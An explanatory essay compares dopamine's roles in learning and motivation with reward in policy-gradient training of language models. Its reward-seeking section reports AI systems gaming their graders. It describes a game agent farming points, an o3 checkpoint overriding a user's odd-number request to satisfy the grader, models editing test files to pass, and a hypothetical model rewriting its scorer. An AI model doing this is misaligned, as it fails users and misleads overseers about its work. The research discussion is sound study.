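# Dopamine as a learning signal and a motivator, compared with reward in policy-gradient training

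## What is the difference between a signal that teaches and a signal that motivates?

Dopamine is a chemical that certain nerve cells release to influence other nerve cells. It helps animals learn from rewards and also affects how strongly they pursue rewards in the moment. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, a scoring procedure rates what it did, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring actions more likely. Much of the reinforcement learning that companies apply to language models uses a family of methods called policy-gradient training. Neuroscientists use "reward" to mean an event, such as the arrival of food or juice, while engineers use it to mean a number. The shared word can lead people to assume that reward does the same job in a brain and in a neural network.

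A teaching signal changes what an animal will do next time, while a motivating signal changes how hard it works now. For example, a hungry rat might be in a chamber where each press of a lever delivers a food pellet. When the pellet lands, a teaching signal in the rat's brain would strengthen the connections that led to the press. The rat's behaviour need not change at that moment, but it would go to the lever sooner when it was back in the chamber the next day. A motivating signal would make the rat press faster and put up with a stiffer lever, but once the signal faded, the rat would return to its old pace and be no different the next day.

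Learning requires a lasting change, such as a stronger synapse (the junction between two nerve cells), while carrying out an action requires neural activity that can rise and fall quickly. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (2025), a review of the evidence on both, counts anything quicker than one second as fast. Berke (2018), in *What does dopamine mean?*, distinguishes the two by direction in time. Motivation "looks forward", using predictions of future reward to energise what the animal is doing, while learning "looks backwards" at recent situations and actions and revises their value. Learning and motivation affect each other, so they usually occur together in ordinary behaviour. The pellet that teaches the rat to press, for example, may also make it keener to press again. But Berke points out that animals will work for a reward even when nothing surprising is happening and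 there is little left to learn, and that they may work harder as they get closer to it.

### Learning without performance

Psychologists made this distinction, between learning and performance, long before anyone recorded from a dopamine neuron. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as the relatively permanent changes in behaviour or knowledge that support later retention and use, and performance as the temporary fluctuations that an observer can measure during or just after practice.

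The classic evidence comes from a 1930 experiment in which Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran three groups of rats through a maze once a day for 17 days. The first group found food at the goal every day. The second never did, and the experimenters lifted these rats out when they reached the goal. The third found no food for the first ten days, but did from day 11. Until then, the third group made as many errors as the second. Macmillan's textbook figure *Latent learning of a maze* shows that by day 12 the third group ran the maze as well as the first.

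One meal could hardly have taught the rats the whole maze. They must already have known much of it, and the food gave them a reason to use what they knew. Soderstrom and Bjork conclude that reinforcement is necessary to reveal learning but not to produce it, and Ormrod (2008) notes that such results cast doubt on Edward Thorndike's law of effect, the early principle that reward strengthens a response. Getting out of the maze may have been a small reward for the "unrewarded" groups, and the meal on day 11 did teach the rats that the goal now held food. Still, they had built up knowledge of the maze without showing it, and they used it almost at once when they stood to gain more.

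Learning theorists built the distinction into their equations. Clark Hull, who worked in the opposing stimulus-response tradition, separated a response's "habit strength" from its "momentary reaction potential". According to Soderstrom and Bjork, theorists measured habit strength by how well a response persists after the rewards stop, or by how fast the animal relearns it. They measured momentary reaction potential by how probable, frequent or quick the response is at present. For the rat at the lever, the number of presses after the pellets run out indicates habit strength, and the current number of presses per minute indicates reaction potential.

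### Where dopamine comes in

The dopamine neurons relevant here sit in two neighbouring areas of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra pars compacta. Their fibres run forward to the forebrain, mainly to the striatum, a large structure that helps select and start actions. The nucleus accumbens, a frequent subject of reward research, is the lower, inner part of the striatum. Dopamine can change how strongly other cells' signals drive striatal neurons from then on, which would suit a teaching signal, and how readily those neurons fire at that moment, which would suit a motivating one.

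Dopamine's motivating role attracted attention before its teaching role. In the 1970s researchers found ways to destroy dopamine pathways selectively, and rats with this damage moved very little. Berke stresses that they could still swim when an experimenter put them in cold water, and that when someone put food in their mouths, they ate it and showed signs of enjoying it. But they would not make an effort to get food.

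This looks like a loss of motivation, but Berke grants that learning may explain part of it. A lasting lack of dopamine could act like an endless run of disappointments, lowering the value of every action until the rat stopped trying any of them. Researchers disagree about how much dopamine motivates once such learning effects are excluded. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* accepts that dopamine can both teach and motivate, but argues that at the levels the brain normally produces, its fast effects on movement are limited and its contribution to learning is stronger.

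### Weights, activations and runtime

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. Its weights are stored connection strengths that stay the same between conversations unless somebody trains the network further. Its activations are temporary values computed from the current input, and they last only until the task is done. The weights determine the network's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is what it writes next.

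At runtime, a network computes outputs. During training, an algorithm changes the network's weights. Reinforcement learning alternates between the two. Suppose a model is given a programming problem. It writes a program at runtime, and a grader, such as a set of tests or another model, gives the program a numerical score. The training algorithm adjusts the weights only after this, making programs that scored above some comparison level more likely and the others less likely. The model then attempts more problems with slightly different weights.

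The psychologists' distinction between learning and performance carries over fairly well. A weight update is learning because it persists, while a change in activations is closer to performance. For example, if the instructions include a requirement that the program run fast, the model will write differently during that conversation, but its weights will stay the same. The rat's surge of effort at the lever has no obvious counterpart, because in the standard set-up the reward number goes to the training algorithm and never enters the network's activations.

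*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022), a LessWrong essay, compares reinforcement learning to breeding dogs. A breeder asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do, and kills the rest. Eventually this produces a dog that sits on command, though no dog has ever had a biscuit. In the more common explanation, a dog gets a biscuit for sitting, likes biscuits, and so sits to get more. The breeding comparison is loose, because training gradually adjusts one network rather than selecting from many. But it gets the order of events right. The network acts, the action is scored, and training uses the score to change the network, which never receives the score as an input.

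### Three things that go by the name of reward-seeking

Whether animals or networks "seek reward" depends on which of these one means:

1. Pursuing things that have brought reward. The rat presses because food has followed pressing. The model writes the kind of program that has scored well.
2. Choosing what one believes will bring reward or, for a model, what it believes a grader will score well.
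3. Pursuing the reward signal itself, even without the thing it stood for.

Stimulus-response theorists thought that past reinforcement was enough to explain the rat's behaviour. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes their favourite analogy, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming sensations to outgoing movements. A rat that worked this way could press a lever without any idea of food. Similarly, a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners needed no idea of a score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program circled endlessly, crashing into targets for points, and never finished the race. This kind of specification gaming, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend, requires no belief about who or what keeps the score.

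The rat's beliefs matter when the source of the food changes. Suppose it learns, without ever having pressed a second lever, that the pellets now come from that one. If only past reinforcement drives it, it will keep pressing the old lever until enough presses have failed, but if it acts on what it expects, it will switch immediately. Tolman's rats similarly used what they had learned about the maze once they knew there was food at the end.

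Højmark and colleagues give an example of the same kind from a language model. A user asks for an odd number, but a block of data attached to the request shows that the grader rewards even ones. An intermediate version of OpenAI's o3 model, saved late in a training run that included no safety training, noted the conflict and chose what the grader rewarded. The researchers selected this transcript as an illustration, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens. It does show what the belief about the grader adds, since the model had to take account of the grader to set the user's request aside.

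There is also a famous case of animals pursuing the signal itself. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that electrical stimulation of several regions of the rat brain reinforced behaviour, and rats would press a lever to get it. Later researchers disrupted the effect by blocking dopamine. The rats pressed the lever even though it brought them no food or other benefit. They needed no beliefs about their own brains to do this, and their behaviour could be described as ordinary reinforcement with electrical stimulation in place of food. A language model would do the equivalent if it rewrote the scoring program to give every answer full marks and left the programming problem unsolved.

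A single act can fit all three descriptions. Højmark and colleagues studied two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks where only passing the tests counted. Both learned to edit the test files. A model might do that because editing has scored well before, because it believes the grader will accept the result, or because it is aiming for the score itself. The edit alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so one has to ask what the model would have done if it had believed something else about the grader.

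Højmark and colleagues build their definition on that question. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so earning high reward is not enough. The degree can vary with the setting, so a model might reason about graders in programming tasks but never in casual chat. The definition covers models that want approval for its own sake and models that want it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. It is broader than earlier usage because it also counts tests after training and monitors in deployment as graders. Højmark and colleagues admit that its boundaries are unclear, because a model can be more or less aware of its own situation.

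### The argument to be tested

Together, the two halves suggest an argument that reward-seeking should come less naturally to networks than to animals. While the lever is in front of the rat, dopamine acts on the circuits that decide whether pressing is worth the effort, so the prospect of reward affects the rat's choice before any reward arrives. In a policy-gradient network, reward only changes the weights after the act and is never present in the calculation that chooses what to do. Unlike the network, the rat therefore has something inside it that it can come to pursue for its own sake, as the rats with electrodes did.

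*Models Don't “Get Reward”* largely supports this conclusion. It argues that a model will not learn the goal of getting more reward, because the model never receives the reward as input. But it also allows that training could favour a model with an internal goal that closely tracks the score.

The argument could fail if dopamine turns out to have little immediate effect on behavior and mostly teaches, because rats and networks would then be more alike than the argument allows. It could also fail if models in practice encounter something that works like reward while they are still acting, such as a test result in the text they are working from. The inference from mechanism to motive is the least secure step. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has usually been trained on a lot of text about graders and rewards. It can therefore have beliefs about what a grader will reward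 without ever receiving a reward as an input. If choices based on those beliefs score well, weight updates alone might be enough to strengthen them.

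## How does dopamine teach?

An animal learns very little from a reward it fully expects. Leon Kamin demonstrated this in rats in the late 1960s, with an effect called blocking. Once a rat has learned that one cue predicts an outcome, it learns almost nothing about a second cue that is added before the same outcome. The second cue comes just before the outcome every time, but the outcome is no longer a surprise. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) credits blocking with ruling out the older idea that animals link any two events that occur close together in time.

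Neuroscientists call the surprise a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal received, or newly expects, and the reward it expected before. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published an equation in which each trial strengthens or weakens an association in proportion to the surprise. Their model treated a trial as a single event, so it could not explain how animals learn at what point in a trial to expect the reward. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, which recalculates the error from moment to moment. In the leading theory of how dopamine teaches, brief bursts and dips in its release, called phasic dopamine, signal this error.

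### The temporal-difference error

The algorithm divides experience into states, such as "the light has just come on" or "the light came on a second ago". For each state it stores a value, V, which estimates how much reward is still to come. A discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, shrinks the value of a reward for every step of delay. When the animal moves from one state to the next, the error is:

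δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Here r is a number for the reward that arrived during the step. Together, r and γV(next state) give a fresh estimate of what the current state was worth, made one step later and with more information. The error δ (delta) is the fresh estimate minus the old one. The algorithm then corrects the old estimate:

V(current state) = V(current state) + αδ

The learning rate, α (alpha), sets how much of the error to correct at once.

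Suppose that a monkey sees a light and then, one step later, gets juice worth 1. To keep the sums simple, let γ be 1 and α be 0.5. All values start at 0, so on the first trial the light produces no error and the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = +1. The value of the light rises to 0.5. On the second trial the monkey half expects the juice, so the error at the juice is only +0.5, and the light's value rises to 0.75. The light now produces an error of its own, because it takes the monkey from a state worth nothing to a state worth something. After many trials the light is worth 1 and the errors settle:

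| | Error at the light | Error when juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning, juice arrives | 0 | +1 |
| After learning, juice arrives | +1 | 0 |
| After learning, juice withheld | +1 | −1 |

The monkey cannot tell when the light will come on, so the predicted value of the state before it stays close to zero. The prediction error at the light therefore does not fade.

When the gap between light and juice is longer, value spreads backwards one step per trial. On the first trial, only the last state before the juice gains value. On the next trial, reaching that state produces a positive error, which raises the value of the state before it. The algorithm can therefore learn from an improved prediction before any reward arrives.

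Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* that the algorithm doesn't specify what drives an animal's response to a cue, and that researchers typically assume the response follows the estimated value.

### Recordings from monkeys

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that dopamine neurons signal this error. Schultz had by then been recording from these neurons in monkeys for more than a decade. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes the task. A small light came on, the monkey pressed a lever and juice followed. The neurons fired when juice came unexpectedly. Once the monkey had learned the task, they fired when the light came on instead, and their rate did not change when the juice arrived. If no juice came, their firing dropped at the time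 it was due.

The drop in firing is the hardest part to explain without a prediction. Nothing happened at that moment for the neurons to respond to, so their firing must have depended on some estimate of what should have happened and when.

The match was close, but not every neuron showed it. Dudhabhate and Costa put the share of recorded neurons that behaved this way at 55 to 80%. They add that later work has found the pattern most clearly in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens, while many dopamine neurons with other targets do not follow it.

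The size of the response also fits, with some complications. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (Schultz, 2013) reports that the burst begins within a tenth of a second and lasts less than two tenths. Its rate can reach three times the baseline, but the baseline is only three to five impulses per second, so the rate can't fall far after a disappointment. According to Schultz, however, the length of the pause varies with the size of the disappointment, and almost all dopamine neurons pause together, which makes the signal hard to miss. When monkeys had to wait between 2 and 16 seconds for the same amount of juice, the neurons responded less to cues for longer waits, as discounting implies. A single γ would make value fall by the same proportion each second, but a curve that drops steeply at first and then flattens generally fitted the neurons' responses better.

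### Does the signal cause learning?

Recordings cannot show whether dopamine causes learning, because a neuron might fire in proportion to surprise without teaching the animal anything. *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) tested this by adding a burst of dopamine neuron firing when the theory predicts none. The experiment used optogenetics, a technique that makes selected neurons sensitive to light so that researchers can trigger them through an optical fibre in the brain.

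Their rats first learned that a tone meant they could get sugar water by putting their heads into a port. The researchers then presented the tone together with a visual cue and gave the same sugar water. Ordinarily the tone would block learning about the visual cue. But for one group, each delivery of sugar water came with a one-second train of light pulses that made dopamine neurons fire, imitating a positive error. The researchers then presented the visual cue alone, without sugar water or stimulation. On the first trial, the rats that had been stimulated during sugar water delivery spent more time in the port than either of two control groups. One control group was littermates whose dopamine neurons did not respond to the light. The other received the same stimulation between trials, so the timing of the burst evidently mattered.

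Like the maze experiments, the test separated learning from performance. The stimulation had ended, so it could not have been energising the rats as they went to the port. But the effect was modest, and the difference between the groups, averaged over all three test trials, was not quite statistically significant.

Steinberg and colleagues also tried cancelling a negative error. They replaced the sugar water with plain water, which normally makes rats lose interest in the tone, and stimulated dopamine neurons when the water arrived. These rats kept responding much more than the controls. The next day, without stimulation, they still reached the port sooner than the controls but no longer spent more time in it.

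The stimulation did not seem to teach the rats by making the drink more rewarding. When researchers stimulated rats while they drank one of two flavours they liked equally, the rats did not come to prefer that flavour.

It is less clear what the rats learned. Under the temporal-difference account, the burst should add value to the cue. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three further experiments in which researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned how events went together. The rats associated each cue with the particular event that followed it, even when that event was worth nothing to them, but the cues did not gain value. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes a result in monkeys that is closer to the original theory. The monkeys saw one picture before juice alone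 and another before juice with added dopamine stimulation, and over 20 to 25 repetitions they came to choose the second picture. Dopamine bursts can therefore cause learning, but that learning may involve more than value.

### A circuit that subtracts

The theory also needs a mechanism in the brain that compares the value of one moment with the value of the moment before. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for it in the connections between dopamine neurons and the striatum. A water reward sets off learning in many parts of the brain at once, so the group, led by Naoshige Uchida at Harvard, stimulated dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens instead. Mice smelled one odour that preceded stimulation on 75% of trials, and another that preceded nothing. The researchers adjusted the stimulation in each mouse to match the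 dopamine response to a drop of water.

Over days of training, the mice developed all three signs of a temporal-difference error. Dopamine rose at the predictive odour and dipped when the stimulation did not come, and the dopamine response to stimulation was about 12% smaller when the odour had predicted it. The rise and the dip were only around 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. Campbell and colleagues suggest that they were so small because the experiment stimulated only a few fibres on one side of the brain, or because a natural reward adds something that the stimulation lacked.

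They traced the predictions to striatal cells called D1 neurons, after the dopamine receptor they carry. These cells responded increasingly to the predictive odour during training, while neighbouring cells with the D2 receptor did not. The D1 neurons did not respond to the dopamine itself. V should behave this way because it estimates future reward and does not register reward when it arrives.

The researchers then stimulated D1 neurons directly in untrained mice and measured dopamine. When they switched on a steady stimulus, dopamine surged, then settled below its normal level, and dipped further when the stimulus ended. The input from D1 neurons evidently has a quick positive effect on dopamine neurons and a delayed negative one, so the dopamine neurons' firing approximates the present value minus the value a moment earlier. The low plateau also fits the equation. If V stays at 1 and γ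 is 0.9, then γV − V is −0.1, while a simple measure of change would give zero. The researchers estimated γ at 0.53 per second, close to the 0.56 that another group had found in mice waiting for rewards, though a third group's estimate was about 0.9.

Together, these results show that dopamine and the D1 neurons form a loop. Dopamine strengthens the D1 neurons' response to whatever came before it, and the D1 neurons drive dopamine according to how their activity changes. To test whether the loop matters for real rewards, Campbell and colleagues trained thirsty mice with water, then used a drug to silence the same part of the nucleus accumbens. Dopamine neurons responded far more to expected water, as though the prediction were no longer being subtracted, but their response to unexpected water did not change.

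*Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) includes reactions from other researchers. Nathaniel Daw of Princeton admired the study but said it remains unclear how the brain decides what a reward is worth, where the error signals go and how different areas use them. Kauê Costa, who co-wrote the history of prediction errors, doubted how far the results apply to mice behaving naturally. The study measured facial movements after the odours, and Costa wanted evidence that the stimulation changed the animals' choices. The mice were also awake, so other brain regions could have taken part. Uchida himself does not think all reward learning depends on this algorithm, or even on dopamine.

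### Looking back from reward to cause

A temporal-difference learner predicts what is likely to follow a cue. Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022) that the brain instead starts from the reward and works backwards to find what came before it. They call their model ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), short for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations".

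For example, a bell might ring before nearly every delivery of juice, in a room where the ceiling lamp is always on. Both precede the juice, but the bell rarely rings at other times, so it is the better candidate for a cause. "Net contingency" measures this difference by comparing how often a cue came before the reward with how often it occurs in general. In ANCCR, dopamine marks an event as meaningful, so that the animal looks for its causes. The animal learns mainly when such an event happens, whereas a temporal-difference learner updates its estimates at every step.

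The two theories are hard to tell apart with the classic experiments. Jeong and colleagues' simulations reproduced dopamine's response to the size and probability of a reward, as well as blocking and its reversal. The finding that a monkey's neurons fire at a light and not at the expected juice therefore doesn't show which theory is right.

Uchida answers no in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* He argues that ANCCR is not unique in looking backwards, because temporal-difference learning also uses an error at the time of reward to revise the values of earlier states. He also objects that Jeong and colleagues tested only simple versions of the older theory, and that suitably modified versions can explain some of their data.

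His strongest evidence comes from a virtual-reality experiment that his group published in 2020. Mice moved along a track towards a reward, and the researchers sometimes teleported them nearer to it or further away. Dopamine jumped briefly after a forward teleport and dropped briefly after a backward one, as a signal of changing value should. Jeong's group had claimed that ANCCR produces this pattern, but Uchida reports that it does not when he simulates the experiment. Dopamine also falls further when an animal misses a reward that it had a 90% chance of getting than when it misses one that it had a 10% chance of getting, and Uchida says that ANCCR needs arbitrary extra assumptions to match this.

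Namboodiri told Mesa that the Harvard circuit does not "totally rule out" ANCCR, which also involves a difference between the value of the current state and the previous one. Both sides would then accept the subtraction that Campbell and colleagues found, and the disagreement would be about what the brain uses it for.

### Dopamine as a learning rate

In both of these theories, dopamine carries the content of what the animal learns. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023) instead proposes a model in which the mouse improves its policy directly, without first learning what each situation is worth. A separate signal of how well the mouse performed sets the direction of the change in policy, and dopamine sets only its size.

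They trained thirsty mice with a half-second tone, a one-second delay and then sweetened water. The water came whatever the mice did, but the mice got faster at collecting it, partly by licking in advance and partly by reacting more quickly. The model's performance error is how much sooner or later than expected the mouse collected the water. The change in a connection is then roughly:

change = β × recent activity at the connection × performance error

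Dopamine corresponds to β (beta), a learning rate that varies from trial to trial. Among nine mice, those with the largest dopamine responses to the water at the start ended up preparing least for it. If dopamine were the error itself, one might expect these mice to have learned more than the others.

They then ran an experiment for which the two ideas make opposite predictions. They boosted dopamine at the moment of reward, in one group of mice only if the mouse had been licking beforehand, and in another only if it had not. If dopamine reinforces whatever the animal has just done, the first group should come to lick more, but the learning-rate model implies that it should lick less. A mouse that licks in advance already expects to collect the water quickly, so chance variation mostly makes it slower than expected, and faster learning from those trials pushes it away from licking. A mouse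 that has not licked expects to be slow, so it is more often faster than expected. As the learning-rate model predicted, mice that received the boost after licking came to lick less than untreated mice, and those that received it after not licking came to lick more.

The result depended on the strength of the stimulation. The boosts in this experiment roughly doubled the natural response to the water. When Coddington and colleagues used much larger and longer boosts after licking, the result reversed and the mice licked more. They suggest that strong stimulation, unlike a natural burst of dopamine, also acts as a positive error. This casts some doubt on earlier causal evidence, since Steinberg and colleagues stimulated for one second, while a natural burst in Coddington's task lasted no more than 0.2 seconds.

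Coddington and colleagues' account is closer to policy-gradient training than to value learning. They built their model on REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient algorithm. The model changes behaviour directly, and it compares performance with expected performance much as policy-gradient training compares a score with a comparison level. In temporal-difference learning, the error changes predictions, and behaviour changes only if something else turns the predictions into action. A simple policy-learning model fitted the mice's behaviour better than a value-learning model with the same number of adjustable parameters.

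In this model, though, dopamine is more like the step size that engineers choose for the weight update than the reward number in policy-gradient training. The performance error is the closer counterpart to the reward, because it determines whether an action becomes more or less likely. "Actor–critic" models can also bring the prediction-error theory closer to policy-gradient training. In these models, one part of the brain uses the prediction error to learn values, and another uses it to adjust the policy.

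Proponents of the prediction-error account can reply directly to one of Coddington and colleagues' findings. Coddington and colleagues paired a flash of light with stimulation matched to a natural reward, and after five days they found no dopamine response to the flash. Only stimulation about five times as strong produced one. Campbell and colleagues also matched their stimulation to a natural reward, but they did find a response to the cue. The two results may be compatible. In Coddington and colleagues' main task, water produced a response of about one unit, and their estimate for the flash was zero, give or take 0.2. They could not have detected a cue response 5% as large as the reward response, like the one Campbell and colleagues found. Reward-sized bursts of dopamine might therefore teach a cue's value, but too weakly on their own to explain how fast animals learn. In some of Campbell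 and colleagues' mice, the neurons changed but the researchers detected no change in movement.

Other prediction-error theorists have revised the theory to cover more than one kind of error. For example, dopamine neurons respond when a reward is replaced by a different one of similar value, which should produce no error if errors reflect only value. Dudhabhate and Costa describe proposals in which different dopamine neurons track several values in parallel, or in which the errors concern features of the world other than value. They expect researchers either to improve the temporal-difference framework significantly or to abandon it.

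## How is wanting a reward different from liking it?

*The debate over dopamine's role in reward* (Berridge, 2006) describes evidence that animals need dopamine to want a reward but not to like it. Berridge thinks dopamine's main effect is to make a reward, or a cue for it, attractive now, rather than to teach. He had fully expected to find support for Roy Wise's proposal, from around 1980, that dopamine turns the taste of food, or the effect of a drug, into enjoyment. That proposal is the main source of the popular description of dopamine as the brain's pleasure chemical, but Wise later withdrew the claim that blocking dopamine reduces pleasure.

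Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, call this attractiveness incentive salience. A cue that has it grabs the animal's attention, and the animal will approach the cue and work for it. *What is the role of dopamine in reward?* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) uses quotation marks to show that "wanting" and "liking" mean brain processes that usually produce conscious desire and pleasure but can occur without them. Both words have that sense here.

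### Reading a rat's face

Researchers used to judge how much an animal liked a food by how much of it the animal ate, or how hard it worked to get it. These measures cannot separate liking from wanting, because both require the animal to go after the food. Berridge's group instead used taste reactivity. They delivered a solution into a rat's mouth through a thin tube, so the rat tasted it without having done anything to get it. They filmed the rat's face and counted its reactions in slow-motion playback. Sugar makes rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws, while bitter quinine makes them gape, shake their heads and rub their chins.

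Human babies make related faces at sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born, and so do apes and monkeys. Berridge notes that larger species make these movements more slowly and that one scaling rule fits the timing from mice to gorillas, which suggests that the species inherited the reactions from a common ancestor. The reactions also change with the animal's condition, so a rat responds more positively to a taste when it is hungry, and with disgust if it got sick after tasting it before. This evidence cannot prove that a rat feels pleasure, and Berridge claims only that the reactions reveal how the brain evaluates a taste.

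### Rats with almost no dopamine

An earlier experiment by the same group had found normal taste reactions in rats that had lost about 85% of the dopamine in part of the striatum. Critics could reply that the remaining 15% was enough for pleasure. To cause a greater loss, Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with a toxin that kills dopamine neurons, at a point where the fibres from both midbrain areas run close together. They reported on 12 rats that ate nothing for the 17 days after surgery, although cereal and chow were always in the cage. The researchers kept these rats alive by feeding them through a tube into the stomach.

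These 12 rats had lost an average of 90% of the dopamine in the neostriatum, the larger upper part of the striatum, and 74% in the nucleus accumbens. Eight had lost more than 98% in the neostriatum, and three of those had lost more than 99% in both areas. Yet the rats showed as many liking reactions to sugar as normal rats did, and more to a strong solution than to a weak one. They also reacted normally to quinine. Berridge and Robinson had picked these rats because they refused food, so the new finding was their response to taste.

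The dopamine-depleted rats' forebrains must still have been influencing their facial reactions, so these were not mere reflexes. Berridge and Robinson gave their rats a sweet drink three times, each time followed by an injection that causes sickness. The dopamine-depleted rats came to gape at the drink as much as normal rats did. Rats whose brainstem has been cut off from the forebrain can still make these reactions, but they cannot learn to gape at a taste that has made them ill.

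Rats with almost no dopamine still learned that a good taste had turned bad, which is evidence against the view that dopamine is needed for all learning about rewards. But the experiment tested only a loss of value. Berridge and Robinson left open whether such rats could learn that something had become better.

Genetic evidence is consistent with the toxin experiments on wanting. *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum* notes that mice engineered to make no dopamine starve to death even when highly palatable food is available.

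### Wanting or effort?

A rat would also stop eating if it could no longer move properly or if every movement took too much effort. Berridge and Robinson reply that their rats moved their tongues, mouths and forelimbs normally when they tasted something. Other rats with extensive dopamine loss groom themselves with at least as many strokes as normal rats. The animals could make many of the movements that eating requires, but did not use them to eat. This is good evidence against paralysis but weaker evidence against the effort explanation, because licking at sugar already in the mouth takes less effort than going to a dish.

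The best evidence that dopamine affects willingness to work comes from John Salamone, who found that low doses of dopamine-blocking drugs make animals settle for an easier option instead of working for a food they prefer. According to *Putting desire on a budget*, a review of dopamine and energy use, he also found that changes in dopamine did not alter which food animals preferred when the food was free. If dopamine determined how attractive each food was, those preferences might have changed too.

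Berridge accepts that dopamine affects effort and general activation, but argues that a function so general cannot explain why animals seek rewards in particular, or why addicts feel compelled to take drugs again. This is a fair criticism of what the effort theory leaves out, but it does not show that the depleted rats were still capable of effort.

Extra dopamine appears to make mice want a sweet reward more without making them run faster or like it more. In *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*, Peciña and colleagues (2003) studied mice with only 10% of the normal amount of the protein that clears dopamine away after its release, which left 70% more dopamine than usual between their cells. The mice learned to run down an alley to a piece of sweet breakfast cereal. During training, the mutants left the start box sooner than ordinary mice,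 turned back less often, and paused about once per trial instead of about 15 times. But they ran no faster while heading towards the cereal, so greater strength or general restlessness would not explain the result. When the researchers offered sugar solutions of three strengths, the mutants showed no more liking than ordinary mice.

However, the mutants had high dopamine both while learning the task and while performing it. They learned in fewer trials, and the ordinary mice had caught up by the end of training, so faster learning could account for some of the mutants' lead. The mutants may also have still wanted the cereal more at the end, but both groups may have reached the fastest time they could manage.

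### What does increase liking

Opioids can increase liking. Morphine makes rats react more positively to sweet tastes, even when researchers inject it only into the shell, or outer part, of the nucleus accumbens. Berridge describes "hedonic hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre, where opioid stimulation amplifies liking. They are in the accumbens and in the ventral pallidum, a nearby structure.

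Benzodiazepines, a class of tranquillisers, also increase liking, and the effect does not require dopamine. When Berridge and Robinson gave dopamine-depleted rats one of these drugs, diazepam, the rats' liking reactions to sugar rose as they did in normal rats. In the three most depleted rats, the average rose from 4.7 reactions to 14.3, but with only three animals the change was not statistically significant.

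These drugs make animals eat more as well as like their food more, so increasing liking usually increases wanting too. But wanting can increase without liking. Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, a region through which dopamine fibres pass, can make a rat eat avidly, yet the rat's facial expressions during the stimulation show no extra liking, and if anything more disgust.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a review, treats differences between wanting and liking as departures from the norm that often involve drugs, other interference with dopamine, or disease. That is a reasonable caution about how often the two differ in daily life, but it doesn't undermine the claim that they depend on different chemistry, which researchers could hardly test without interfering. In people, too, drugs that block dopamine receptors lower ratings of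 how much they want more of a food or drug, but not of how much they like it.

### The Dead Sea salt experiment

So far, a learning theorist could argue that dopamine supplies a learned value and that wanting simply follows this value. Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, designed an experiment in which learned value and wanting should point in opposite directions. (Mike Robinson is not the Terry Robinson of the 1998 study.)

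Researchers trained 12 rats in a chamber with metal levers that came out of the walls. One lever, accompanied by a sound, always appeared before a squirt of salty water into the rat's mouth. The water contained 9% sodium chloride, about three times as much as seawater, and rats find it disgusting. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, appeared before a squirt of sugar solution. A third lever was followed by neither. Pressing the levers did not change what the rats received. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

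After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that together mimic a severe shortage of salt. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never been short of it before. The next day, they presented the levers without any squirts.

The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared. Within a few seconds they sniffed, grasped and nibbled it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They had not yet tasted salt that strong without finding it disgusting. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever, so the injections had not just made them more excitable. Most of the rats also made liking faces towards the end of the salt lever's appearances.

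The researchers let the rats taste the salt again only afterwards, and now the rats liked it. Their positive reactions were 40 times as frequent as on any previous day. If the rats had needed to taste the salt to learn its new value, we would expect the lever to have become more attractive once real salt followed it, but it did not. Several days later, when the rats' salt levels were back to normal, the lever lost much of its appeal, again before they had tasted the strong solution again.

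The evidence that dopamine caused this change is less direct. In separate rats, Mike Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active neurons. In the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons sit, Fos rose by more than 450% when salt-deficient rats saw the salt lever. Salt deficiency alone produced no significant rise there. But Fos shows only that cells were active, and the researchers did not block dopamine to see whether the rats would still approach the lever. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on salt appetite. The two results are compatible, because that experiment tested appetite for salt rather than attraction to a cue for it.

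### Why a stored value is not enough

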